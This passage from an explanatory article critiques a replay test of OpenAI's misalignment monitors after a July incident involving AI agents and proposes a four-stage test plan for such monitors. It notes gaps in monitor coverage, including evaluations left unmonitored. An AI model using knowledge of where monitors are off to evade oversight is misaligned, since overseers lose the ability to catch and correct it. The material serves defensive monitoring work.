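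The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can react quickly to this behaviour. It can't give a false-alarm rate, because it includes only an incident and no ordinary work. A monitor that raised an alarm every 30 minutes, whatever the agents did, would have passed the same test.

The replay also doesn't show how the monitors would do on a new incident. OpenAI strengthened them after July, already knowing what had happened, so the incident is closer to training data than to test data. Even if the incident had been new to the monitors, one detection in one incident is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared and that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

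The replay's results also apply only where the monitors are switched on. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations where the July incident began. If a monitor catches 95% of failures in the activity it covers, but covers only 80% of all activity, it will catch 76% of all failures, assuming failures are equally common in the unmonitored activity.

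### A staged test plan

An operator can find most of these problems before anyone relies on the alarms by testing in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its models, which have to pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use and again before external release. For a monitor, four stages would make sense:

1. **Retrospective test.** The team fixes the onset rule, the alarm unit and the false-alarm budget, then develops the monitor on recorded runs. It compares the monitor with random alarms and with simple predictors based on elapsed time and task difficulty. A replay of a past incident belongs here, alongside plenty of healthy runs.
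2. **Frozen prospective test.** The team sets the threshold on enough separate healthy runs to certify the budget, locks it along with the monitor, then tests both on new runs. Where the environment allows it, the team also resumes copies of flagged runs with and without the intervention to estimate how many it rescues and ruins.
3. **Silent test.** The monitor runs on real traffic while the existing safeguards stay in place. The team measures the base rate, the number of alarms per day and the lead times, and sends reviewers some staged alarms to see how long they take to respond. It then puts these figures into the break-even rule.
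4. **Live test.** People act on the alarms, apart from a random share that the operator can safely withhold. The main result is the difference in outcomes between the two groups, including the healthy runs that the intervention ruined. The operator should decide beforehand how large a loss would end the trial.

For failures too dangerous to allow even once, the silent and live tests can't include withheld alarms. The operator has to rely on simulated incidents and resumed copies, and should expect a less certain estimate of the benefit. In every case, withholding a small share of the alarms that are safe to withhold after the trial ends will keep providing unaltered outcomes for later checks and retraining. If the operator fine-tunes the underlying model or changes the threshold, the monitor should go back to the second stage.
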